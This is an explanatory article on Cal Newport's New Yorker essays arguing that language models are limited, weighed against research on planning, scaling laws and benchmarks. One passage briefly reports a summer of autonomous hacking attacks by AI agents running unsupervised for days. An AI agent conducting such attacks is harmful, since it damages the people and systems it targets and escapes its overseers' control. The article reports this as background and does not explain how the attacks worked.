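# Cal Newport's New Yorker essays on the limits of AI progress

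## What did Cal Newport write about AI, and when?

Cal Newport is a computer science professor at Georgetown University, an author of books on technology and work, and a contributing writer for The New Yorker. Between April 2023 and December 2025, he published four essays there about large language models (LLMs), the neural networks that power chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. In them, he argues that these models are more limited, and are improving more slowly, than their developers (chiefly OpenAI and Anthropic) say.

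Newport has a doctorate from MIT and works on the theory of distributed algorithms, which are procedures that many computers run together by exchanging messages. Much of his work concerns which problems computers can and cannot solve over radio networks with unreliable links. The CV on his website (Newport, 2025) lists dozens of papers in this field and none about language models. It also lists a briefing on AI that he gave to a bipartisan group of senators in June 2023, and eight books for general readers, including *Deep Work*, which has sold more than 1.5 million copies.

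This background qualifies him for part of the job. People in his field prove lower bounds by specifying exactly what a machine can do and then showing that no program running on it can beat some limit. Newport reasons about language models in a similar way, from the design of the network to what it can never do. Such an argument is only as good as its description of the machine, and several of his critics think he left something out. His background gives him less authority on how well a very large network will perform after more training, since researchers learn that by measuring it. He has written about offices for years and knows what people do in them, but he is not an economist, and a forecast of employment or revenue needs other evidence.

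### The four essays

*What Kind of Mind Does ChatGPT Have?* (Newport, 2023) appeared on 13 April 2023, according to *Newport in The New Yorker* from Georgetown's Center for Digital Ethics. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November and the stronger model GPT-4 in March. Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin had just warned in the New York Times that humanity had "summoned an alien intelligence". Newport replied that ChatGPT imitates and recombines human writing by matching patterns on a huge scale, and is therefore neither a mind to fear nor much of a threat to the economy.

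Newport published "Can an A.I. Make Plans?" on 15 March 2024, a year after GPT-4 was released. Microsoft researchers had tested GPT-4 and reported "sparks" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does as well as or better than people across a wide variety of tasks. They had also found simple puzzles that it failed. Newport (2024) discusses those failures and argues that a language model of any size cannot simulate the future and so can never truly plan, although a larger system that combines it with other kinds of program might.

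"What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?" followed on 12 August 2025, days after OpenAI released GPT-5 to a lukewarm reception. Newport wrote it for the magazine's Open Questions column while filling in for the regular columnist, Joshua Rothman. He argues that making models bigger stopped yielding much improvement after GPT-4, that the methods companies turned to instead bring narrower gains, and that AI may advance only gradually for some years.

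The last of the four essays looks back at a prediction from the start of 2025, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. In *Why A.I. Didn’t Transform Our Lives in 2025*, which The New Yorker published on 27 December, Newport reports that agents had become good at programming but that general-purpose agents had failed to emerge. He blames much of this failure on the language models inside agents.

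Newport's other New Yorker essays on AI include one from October 2024 about what it is like to write with ChatGPT, which Nieman Lab (2024) highlighted. In June 2026 he published "Instead of Taking Your Job, A.I. Might Transform It". According to his blog summary of the piece, he found small businesses using AI to build rough software tools for their own use, and saw no sign of a hollowed-out workforce.

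### How a language model works

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Newport explains the idea with an experiment that the mathematician Claude Shannon described in 1948. Shannon wrote down "the", opened a book at random, read until he found "the" again, and copied the word after it, which was "head". Then he looked for "head" on another random page, and kept going this way. The result was nonsense with traces of grammar. Matching the last four words instead of the last one produces far better prose, but the program soon searches for a phrase that isn't in the book.

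Newport's solution is to count near-matches too. Each passage that resembles the current one counts as a vote for the word that followed it, with closer matches counting more, and the program picks semi-randomly among the words with the most votes. To write a *Seinfeld* scene about a sorting algorithm, the program would also need rules that strengthen the votes for words from sitcom scripts, from jokes inside sitcom scripts, and from computer science. No team of people could write enough of these rules by hand, so the program has to learn them in training.

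Training starts with a network whose numbers, called parameters, are random. The training software feeds in a real passage with the end cut off, say "to be or not to", and compares the output with the word that really came next. An untrained network may well produce "dog". The software then adjusts all the parameters very slightly to make "be" more likely. The standard measure of error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the correct token. If the model gave "be" a probability of 1 per cent, the error is 4.6; at 50 per cent it is 0.7. Pre-training, the first and broadest stage, repeats this step an enormous number of times on text that includes much of the public web. A scaling law is a measured relation between the average error and the model's size, data and computing power. In August 2025, Newport based his argument on the claim that scaling laws had stopped producing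 improvements.

The votes are only an analogy. A finished model uses its parameters and does not look anything up in its training text. The parameters of GPT-3, the 2020 model from which ChatGPT descends, would fill hundreds of thousands of printed books. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell compares the layers of a neural network to the floors of a tall building. The input enters at the bottom, each floor transforms it and passes the result up, and the answer comes out at the top.

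A language model produces one token each time text passes through its layers. A control program adds that token to the text and runs the longer text through all the layers again, repeating this until the reply is complete. The model's parameters do not change during this process. In a conversation, the model can use only what training stored in its parameters and what is in the text it is processing.

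Post-training refines a model after pre-training, often by reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, people or an automatic check score them, and the training software shifts the parameters towards the kind of answer that scored well. OpenAI used this kind of post-training to turn a GPT-3 model into a chatbot. Newport likens pre-training to building a car and post-training to souping it up. Few people dispute that the emphasis has moved from pre-training to post-training. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, that year's International AI Safety Report also found that improvements were coming increasingly from post-training. The dispute is over whether post-training can bring only small improvements.

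Reasoning models are the most important product of this shift. Post-training teaches them to write out long intermediate steps before they answer. These steps are ordinary tokens that go back into the model as input, so writing more of them lets the model do more computation on a hard question and build on its earlier work. The first reasoning model Newport discusses is OpenAI's o1, from late 2024.

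An agent adds a second loop around the first. Newport (2026), in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, describes an agent as an old-fashioned computer program that sends a language model the goal and the current state, prompts it for the next step, carries out the reply, updates the state and repeats. In the December 2025 essay, he follows OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, as it adds a page about favourite foods to a man's website. The agent listed the files in the site's directory, opened a promising one, searched it for the right place and inserted a new line of code. Newport, a programmer himself, admitted he would have done it in much the same way.

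### Three different claims

Newport claims that language models have a built-in limit, that AI progress has slowed, and that the economic effects will be modest. Readers on both sides tend to treat these three claims as one. The essays differ a good deal in how much they rely on each claim.

| Essay | Built-in limit | Slower progress | Modest economic effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Yes. If superintelligent AI ever appears, it will not be a language model | No | Yes. ChatGPT "in its current form" is unlikely to disrupt the job market much |
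| March 2024 | Yes. No language model can truly plan, however large | No | Not part of the thesis |
| August 2025 | In part. Newport cites studies in which reasoning models fail on harder or unfamiliar problems | Yes. This is the main claim | Yes, on condition that the sceptics are right |
| December 2025 | Mostly in the words of the critic Gary Marcus, who says the models do not understand how the world works | No. The complaint is that agents missed a forecast | Yes, for 2025 |

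None of the three follows from another. A model could improve quickly towards a limit that it will never pass. Progress can also slow because developers run short of data or money, even if the model's design has no limit.

The economic claim is even looser, because AI's effect on jobs doesn't depend only on how good the technology is. One reader of Newport's blog compared AI to electricity, which people kept finding new uses for long after they understood it. By that reasoning, a model that never improves could still change many jobs. The linguist Emily Bender told Newport that the impact would depend on how many managers "fall for the hype" and reorganise their workplaces around AI, so even a poor tool could do a lot of damage if enough of them did.

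The claims also need different evidence. A single language model that plans properly would refute the March 2024 thesis. The slowdown claim is about the rate of progress over some period, so it can be true of 2024 and false of 2026, and checking it requires measuring how models improve over time. Checking the economic claim requires figures on revenue, output and employment, which can trail the technology by years.

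Critics often miss that nearly all of Newport's August essay concerns language models. Interactivist's *What If A.I. Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This? (Rolls Eyes)* (2025) summed up the essay as a dismissive message that the technology is weaker, the market smaller and everybody's job safer than the enthusiasts say. Newport's headline partly explains the misreading, because it referred to "A.I." in general. He used almost the same title for the companion post on his blog, *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, and a reader objected there that it was "extremely misleading". The reader argued that language models might stall, but that AI is a much broader category and human brains are proof that more capable systems are possible.

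Newport doesn't really disagree with that last point. Introducing the planning essay on his own site, he wrote that programs quite unlike language models can already simulate the future, and that anyone excited or worried about AI should watch how well engineers combine the different kinds of program. In August 2025 he reported Marcus's view that AGI could arrive as early as the 2030s through new techniques. He added that the heavy investment in language models might lead to more complicated systems that do automate jobs, and he recommended writing effective regulation in the meantime.

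Newport also sees uses for the tools. In 2023 he expected them to draft patient notes for doctors and summarise material for journalists. In 2025 he expected programming and academia to "change dramatically" and thought that a few occupations, such as voice acting, might almost disappear. In his blog post he denied that generative AI was "worthless" and praised it for programming, searching and making sense of large amounts of text. Georgetown University's *Professor Cal Newport Featured on NPR’s All Things Considered* quotes him as saying that GPT-5 was "a great piece of technology", though not a transformative one.

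In 2023 Newport assured readers that programs like ChatGPT were "incapable of hatching diabolical plans". By September 2026, after a summer of autonomous hacking attacks, he still did not believe that agents built on language models could become superintelligent on their own, but he wanted AI companies to stop developing agents that run unsupervised for days with access to hacking tools. Such agents, he wrote, can do a great deal of harm without being superintelligent.

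## Can a program that predicts words think or plan?

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the software developer Thomas Ptacek asked it to explain, in the style of the King James Bible, how to get a peanut-butter sandwich out of a VCR. It produced six paragraphs of convincing scripture. Newport opens his April 2023 essay with this exchange and returns to it after explaining Shannon's way of picking one word after another, the weighted votes for the next word, and the rules that training gradually corrects. The recommended method was to slide a knife between the sandwich and the machine and "pry them apart", which would hardly work in a narrow slot, where the obvious solution is to pull the sandwich out.

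Newport's explanation is that ChatGPT has "no internal model of a stuck sandwich" on which to test ways of getting it out. It recombines what people have already written, so it gets the style right but fails to solve the problem. He adds that the network's layers never change after training, and that it has no memory of past conversations and no picture of its surroundings to revise when something new comes in. Newport thinks consciousness depends on a constantly updated sense of oneself as a separate thing in the world. He concludes that ChatGPT is not a few improvements away from HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and that such programs cannot hatch "diabolical plans".

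Newport's account of the mechanism is accurate, but much of his conclusion doesn't follow from it. Next-word prediction is the task the network learns to do. We can't infer from the task alone what the learned rules compute, and by Newport's own account nobody wrote those rules. Suppose a story mentions that Anna moved her key from the drawer to the safe, and three pages later she goes to fetch it. A network that keeps track of the key will predict the next few words better than one that doesn't, so training will favour rules that track keys if the network can form them. Researchers have to examine the network to find out whether it does.

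The argument that a machine can't plan because it isn't conscious is also weak. An ordinary chess program looks many moves ahead, and nobody thinks it is conscious. A machine could therefore make plans without any sense of itself.

### What researchers have found inside

Evidence against the "no internal model" premise already existed when Newport wrote. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model on records of Othello, a game in which each move must trap and flip at least one of the opponent's discs. The model, Othello-GPT, received each game only as a string of tokens, one for each square played. Nobody gave it the rules or told it that there was a board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training.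 To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without any of the games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. That copy's error rate was only 0.02 per cent.

They then trained a second small network, called a probe, to work out from Othello-GPT's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. At best, the probe got 1.7 per cent of squares wrong, compared with 26 per cent for an untrained Othello-GPT. A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so the researchers also edited the internal activity until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour. Othello-GPT's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the work with seven language models and recovered the board layout with up to 99 per cent accuracy.

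So learning to predict tokens can give a network an internal model of something it has never seen. But Othello is a very small domain, and these networks had trained on a huge number of games. Marcus, in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, called the Othello finding the only solid result of its kind and pointed to chess, whose rules chatbots have read many times. ChatGPT could correctly explain that a queen cannot jump over a knight, and then try to make that move in a game. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher got OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to make illegal moves after four moves in one game and six in another. These examples show that the models' picture of the board was unreliable in 2025, but not that they had no picture. People playing blindfold chess also make illegal moves, largely because their mental picture of the board is unreliable.

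*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) tests planning more directly, by examining how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a small commercial model made by Anthropic, where the researchers work. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "starving rabbit". The researchers found that internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had guessed that it wrote word by word without much forethought. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model steered its sentence towards "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, they inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with that word 70 per cent of the time, usually after changing the earlier words to lead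 up to it.

The researchers found such planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and their method gives them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tested models of different sizes from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family. They counted something as planning only if an internal representation of a later word caused the model both to produce that word and to choose earlier words that fit it. For example, "Someone who handles financial records is" should be followed by "an" only because the word after that is "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80 per cent of the "an" cases right, and did worse when Hanna and Ameisen switched off its internal representations of words such as "accountant".

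However, even the larger Qwen models seldom planned far ahead on rhyming couplets. *What's the plan?* (2026) is more positive, reporting evidence of implicit planning in 23 openly available models. These studies show planning over a short stretch of text, and Hanna and Ameisen found that this planning improves with model size, which poses a problem for Newport's next argument.

### The argument from simulation

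By March 2024 Newport had given up part of his earlier view. In "Can an A.I. Make Plans?" he concedes that mixing and matching existing text cannot explain how GPT-4 plays chess, because a game soon reaches positions that nobody has written about. He now argues that the limit lies in planning, which means simulating the future by imagining different actions, seeing where each leads, and comparing them. A language model sends its input through a fixed series of layers in one direction and cannot go back or explore other possibilities along the way. On his blog, Newport calls this design "static and feedforward" and says that making a model larger or training it more will never enable "true planning".

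His main evidence comes from Microsoft's tests of GPT-4. Sébastien Bubeck's team gave the model the equation 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 = 92 and asked it to change one number on the left so that the total became 106. GPT-4 confidently gave a wrong answer. The team also asked for a poem that made sense and ended with its first line in reverse. GPT-4 began with "I heard his voice across the crowd", so it had to finish with the ungrammatical "Crowd the across voice his heard I". Other researchers found that GPT-4 struggled with stacking blocks, scheduling shipments and the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs that Apple researchers later used in a critique of reasoning models.

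The essay's 12 per cent figure comes from *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), a NeurIPS conference paper. The researchers described simple worlds to several models, asked for a series of actions that would reach a goal, and checked the plans by computer. GPT-4 did best, but only about 12 per cent of its plans worked on average. Without a worked example, it solved 210 of 600 problems that involved restacking three to five blocks. When the researchers disguised the same problems by changing the names, such as "pick up" to "attack", GPT-4 solved one of the 600. Of 50 people who tried one of the undisguised problems, 39 succeeded.

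These are real failures, and the disguised blocks are strong evidence that GPT-4 relied on familiar words. It is less clear that GPT-4 failed because it couldn't simulate the future. The equation can be solved by subtraction and division, without simulating anything. The new total is 14 higher, and 14 is two sevens, so the 4 must become a 6. GPT-4 lacked these intermediate steps.

One of Newport's readers pointed out the weak point in a comment on the blog post. The reader wrote that the network is feedforward while it produces a single token, but each token then goes back into the input, so "there is, in fact, a loop". A chatbot can write a plan and then follow it. The reader added that, with some extra training, it could also call outside functions that store information for it or delete its last few tokens when it has gone wrong. Newport himself had described the loop in his 2023 essay.

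A network with *L* layers can carry out roughly *L* sequential steps before it has to produce a token. The loop raises this to roughly *L* × *T* steps if the model writes *T* tokens of working and reads them back. With 100 layers and 10,000 tokens, that makes a million steps instead of a hundred. Newport's argument therefore puts a limit on what a model can do in a single pass, but has little bearing on a model that writes at length before it answers.

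According to a reply to the reader on the blog, working this way "would be terribly inefficient". "Elite AI researchers", according to the same reply, expected language models to handle language and planning engines to handle planning, with a control program connecting them. That expectation may have been reasonable at the time, but it differs from the essay's claim, because an inefficient method can still work and engineers can make it more efficient.

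The essay's example of such a combination is Cicero, which Meta built in 2022 to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private, make alliances, and then all move at once. Cicero's planning engine predicted what each player would do, given the board and the conversation so far, and looked for a good move in response. Its language model then wrote messages to suit the plan. In 40 online games, Cicero scored more than twice the human average. Systems like this led Newport to forecast that clever combinations would matter more than the size of any single language model.

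Experiments supported that too. Valmeekam and colleagues took 50 block problems that GPT-4 had failed and had an automatic checker point out its mistakes, up to 15 times per problem. With this help, GPT-4 solved 41 of them. Asking it to write out the state of the blocks after every move hardly helped, so although the loop existed in 2023, GPT-4 couldn't make much use of it.

### How the forecast turned out

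OpenAI released o1-preview, the first version of its reasoning model o1, in September 2024, six months after the essay. The 600 block problems are part of PlanBench, a set of planning tests by the same research group. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) found in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* that o1-preview solved 97.8 per cent of them and 52.8 per cent of the disguised ones. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) ran a fuller evaluation in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, which included 200 problems about delivering packages by truck and aeroplane. The model solved 94 per cent of these, while GPT-4's best result had been 14 per cent.

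o1-preview still solved only 24 per cent of 110 longer block problems, which need at least 20 moves. When the researchers made the goal impossible, it recognised this in 27 per cent of cases and usually offered a plan anyway. Running it on a hundred problems cost about $42, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 of the original problems in a fraction of a second each.

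OpenAI kept the details of o1's training secret. Valmeekam and colleagues guessed that the company had used reinforcement learning to reward useful chains of reasoning, perhaps with further search when the model answered a question. They thought o1 was different enough from earlier models to need a new name, "large reasoning model". If o1 had contained a hidden planning engine, Newport could fairly have claimed it as a success for his forecast.

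Later models with published weights make that defence difficult. QwQ-32B, from Alibaba's Qwen team, is a single network trained by reinforcement learning to write long chains of reasoning. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, found that it solved 96 per cent of plain block problems and about a third of the disguised ones. Over the first 7,000 tokens or so, the model's internal representation of a disguised action such as "attack" moved away from the word's usual meaning and towards its role in the puzzle. When the researchers inserted these later representations near the start of the working, accuracy rose from 33 to as much as 43 per cent. The weights stayed fixed throughout, while the activity that the network computed from its own growing text changed. A static network can evidently build up a representation of a problem and revise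 it.

QwQ's base model showed a similar change when it read QwQ's written reasoning, but it did not produce reasoning as long and useful on its own. This suggests that post-training taught the model to use an ability it already had, which counts against Newport's statement that more intense training could not help.

The blog reply had cited Noam Brown, a leading researcher on Cicero, as evidence for the opposite view. According to the reply, OpenAI had presumably hired him to build other kinds of model that would work with language models. But he later helped develop o1, in which the language model does its own planning in text.

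Newer models have gone much further. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new problems in the style of an international planning competition. Some involve hundreds of blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. The language models had no tools, and a program checked every plan. The researchers then replaced all the names in the problems with random strings and repeated the test.

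| Program | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a competition-winning planner | 234 | 234 |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro thus beat the best conventional planner on the ordinary version and nearly matched it on the disguised one. In four of the eight kinds of disguised problem, its reasoning shows that it recognised a well-known puzzle from the structure. In the other four it recognised nothing, yet it solved almost as many problems as it had in their undisguised versions. The conventional planners are far cheaper to run and keep a clear lead at finding the shortest plan. Even so, by the test Newport relied on, the claim that language models cannot plan is now false.

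His positive forecast has done better, though the results depend on the model. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, had language models translate a problem into a formal planning language, passed it to a planning engine, and translated the answer back. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored between 7 and 49 per cent on four PlanBench tasks without the engine, and between 90 and 100 per cent with it. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored about 97 per cent alone, and the engine did not improve its score. GPT-5.4's low scores may partly reflect how the researchers ran it, since the smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 77 per cent without the engine. A planning engine can still improve a weak planner or guarantee a correct answer, but the best models no longer need one for problems of this size.

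Mathematics is a harder test than stacking blocks because there is no fixed list of moves to choose from. In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the best school pupils. That score was enough for a gold medal. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without a formal proof checker.

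### The exchange with James Somers

The New Yorker has also published the opposite view. "The Case That A.I. Is Thinking" (November 2025), by the writer and programmer James Somers, starts from the idea that thinking means using a compressed model of the world to predict what will happen. After talking to researchers who study how language models work internally, Somers concluded that next-token prediction looks much like this. He doesn't believe ChatGPT has an inner life, but he does think it has some grasp of its subject.

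In *When it Comes to AI*, Newport praised the essay for examining how language models work internally. He contrasted it with remarks by the biologist Bret Weinstein on Joe Rogan's podcast. Weinstein had compared a language model to a baby that runs "little experiments" to learn what to say to get what it wants, and had suggested that the model would eventually become conscious. Newport objected that a trained model is fixed, has no desires and runs no experiments. He wrote that it "doesn't plot or plan or learn" and has "no updatable model of its world". But he accepted Somers's point that a fixed network can encode "an impressive amount of understanding".

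This is a considerable change from 2023, when Newport said that ChatGPT had no actual conception of what it was talking about. He and Somers now agree that language models contain some understanding and that this doesn't make them conscious. His remaining objections vary in strength. He is right that a language model has no continuous inner life, because it does no computing between requests and its weights don't change when someone talks to it. But Othello-GPT's internal board changed with every move, and o1 had been solving PlanBench problems for a year by the time Newport wrote that language models do not plan.

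## Did AI progress stall after GPT-4?

Newport begins his August 2025 essay with the years when making language models bigger made them better. In January 2020, a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan published the paper that made scaling laws famous. The paper predicted that language models would keep improving as developers made them larger and trained them on more text, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 seemed to confirm this. In November 2024, The Information reported that the next big model, code-named Orion, improved on earlier models by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Elon Musk's company xAI then pre-trained Grok 3 on 100,000 H100 chips, with many times the computing power that reportedly went into GPT-4, but the model did not outperform its competitors by much.

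The companies therefore turned to post-training. Newport grants that this produced better code and more natural prose, but to him the gains feel like a software update. He compares post-training to souping up a Camry, which can be very useful, but "no amount of tweaking will turn it into a Ferrari", so he expects gradual advances. His evidence includes the mixed reviews of GPT-5, two papers on the failures of reasoning models, and a remark by Marcus that he did not hear many companies calling the 2025 models a lot more useful than those of 2024.

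### What the scaling law predicts

Newport calls the power law in Kaplan's paper "an aggressive curve that resembles a hockey stick". In fact it is a curve of diminishing returns. Kaplan's team found that, if developers spend their computing power efficiently, the prediction error falls roughly like this:

error ∝ (computing power)^−0.05

Ten times the computing power multiplies the error by 10^−0.05, a cut of about 11 per cent. Each further 11 per cent cut takes another tenfold increase, and halving the error takes about a million times the computing power. A company that spends ten times more and gets a slightly better predictor has therefore got the result the law predicts. To show that the law had failed, Newport would need a model whose error was higher than the curve predicts, and the reports about Orion discuss its quality rather than its error.

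Newport also writes that GPT-3 was ten times larger than GPT-2, but it was more than a hundred times larger, with 175 billion parameters to GPT-2's 1.5 billion. The GPT-3 paper does use the figure of ten, but to compare GPT-3 with other large models of the time. The improvement that impressed people in 2020 therefore took a hundredfold increase in size.

The hockey stick better describes how the models seemed to their users. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pre-training error in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives the error as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Since the error is the average of −ln *p*, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of 37 per cent and GPT-4 gave it 40 per cent. This increase of three percentage points accompanied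 one of the most celebrated improvements in the history of AI. Scaling laws predict a model's error, but no known law predicts from that error how useful the model will be.

### Did larger models stop paying off?

Newport was reporting a common view. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had written in January that pre-training might be "hitting a wall" and that companies were turning to reasoning instead. OpenAI's record supports this account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the pre-training error hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5.

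OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. According to Mowshowitz, its error was similar to that of GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, which suggests that the extra size did make it a better predictor. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had used less computing power to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, having put more of its effort into post-training. The disappointment with GPT-5 is therefore weak evidence about what larger pre-training can do. Newport comes close to conceding this in his essay when he describes GPT-5 as a refinement of recent post-trained products and not really a new model.

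Progress in pre-training then sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a line to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. The error fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A model with an error of about 0.76, equivalent to a typical probability of 47 per cent, began producing the mathematical breakthroughs of 2026. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes the record as confirmation that pre-training never stopped mattering and had only become "boring" next to reinforcement learning.

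In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong forum user gw (2026) thinks the flat stretch occurred because OpenAI failed to scale up its pre-training for two years. Once the company fixed the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research and a stock of unused computing power together. On this account, the "wall" was largely one company's engineering trouble, and the steep fall in 2026 is partly catching up, so it may not last.

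The measurements have weaknesses too. OpenAI took the test text from its own code, and Raschka mentions that developers adjust the share of code in the training mix. More code in training could lower this error without making a model better at everything. After GPT-4, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens. If the figures do not correct for that, and the newer tokens are longer and harder to predict, the change accounts for part of the flat stretch. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

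Trouble at OpenAI can't explain Grok 3. Grok 3 does show that a very large number of chips won't put a company far ahead of its rivals, and Kaplan, now chief science officer at Anthropic, unexpectedly supports Newport on this point. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities, though he still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for research. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

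Better data is another way to improve pre-training without more chips. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of the public training methods and public text collections of 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times more efficient, compared with 3.7 times for newer model designs and training methods. These were small experiments, but they show why a company can improve its pre-training a great deal after it stops making its models much bigger. Newport treats model size and pre-training as nearly the same thing.

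### Two papers on reasoning models

Newport's argument also depends on post-training being weak. He first cites Apple's June 2025 paper "The Illusion of Thinking", which tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable difficulty: the Towers of Hanoi, a game of jumping checkers, a river crossing and block stacking. On easy versions, ordinary language models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models were ahead on moderately hard versions, but beyond a certain difficulty both kinds scored zero. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write shorter reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method for the Towers of Hanoi hardly helped.

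A very small error rate can produce this kind of sudden collapse. Moving *n* discs takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, and the models had to list every one. A model that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time will finish the 1,023 moves for ten discs in 36 per cent of attempts, but the 4,095 moves for twelve discs in fewer than 2 per cent. In a published reply, the researcher Alex Lawsen added that the longest answers would not fit within the models' output limits. He also found that the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three had no solution, yet the models had lost marks for not solving them. The models could write a short program to print the Hanoi moves when he asked for one.

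One of Apple's results holds up despite these objections. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about a hundred correct moves in the Towers of Hanoi, but it erred after a handful of moves in a river-crossing puzzle that takes only eleven. The Towers of Hanoi appear all over the web and that river crossing is much rarer, so the model was probably relying on familiarity, as GPT-4 did with the blocks. Later models have become much better at long and disguised planning problems, so Apple's result is better evidence about the models of early 2025 than about a limit of post-training.

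In the second paper, researchers at Arizona State University called chain-of-thought reasoning "a brittle mirage" outside the training data. They trained small language models from scratch on strings of letters. The models learned to shift letters along the alphabet or rotate their positions, and to write out the steps. They did well on the kinds of problem they had trained on, but their accuracy fell steeply when the researchers combined the operations in new ways or changed the length of the strings. The models often wrote sensible-looking steps but gave the wrong answer.

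The design has an advantage, because the researchers knew exactly what was in their models' training data. But a small model trained only on a few operations on letters is a poor stand-in for one trained on much of the web and a huge range of problems. The experiment left out that breadth, which might be what lets reasoning carry over to new cases.

### Comparing like with like

In *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, Garrison Lovely, a journalist who writes the newsletter Obsolete, replied to Newport and to similar articles in New Scientist and the Financial Times. He argued that people had compared GPT-4 with much older technology and GPT-5 with rivals only a few months old. GPT-3 came out 34 months before GPT-4. By the time of GPT-5, competing companies were releasing better models almost every month, so users saw the improvement in small steps. Lovely thinks OpenAI's second reasoning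 model, announced in December 2024, was such an advance that it deserved the name GPT-5 more than the model that received it.

The improvement was also hard to see on old tests. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-3 scored 44 out of 100 and GPT-4 scored 86, so GPT-5 could not repeat the jump. Tests with more room for scores to rise showed large gains. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real programming problems, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8 per cent and GPT-5 solved 65 per cent. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, scores rose from 9.3 per cent for GPT-4o, from May 2024, to nearly 97 per cent for GPT-5 Pro.

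Lovely's preferred measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, runs each model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of roughly this form:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for a task, *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The first four rows below are the figures Lovely used, and the others come from 2026. METR has revised its tasks, so older and newer figures are only roughly comparable.

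| Model | Released | Horizon at 50 per cent success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 53 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | about 16 hours |

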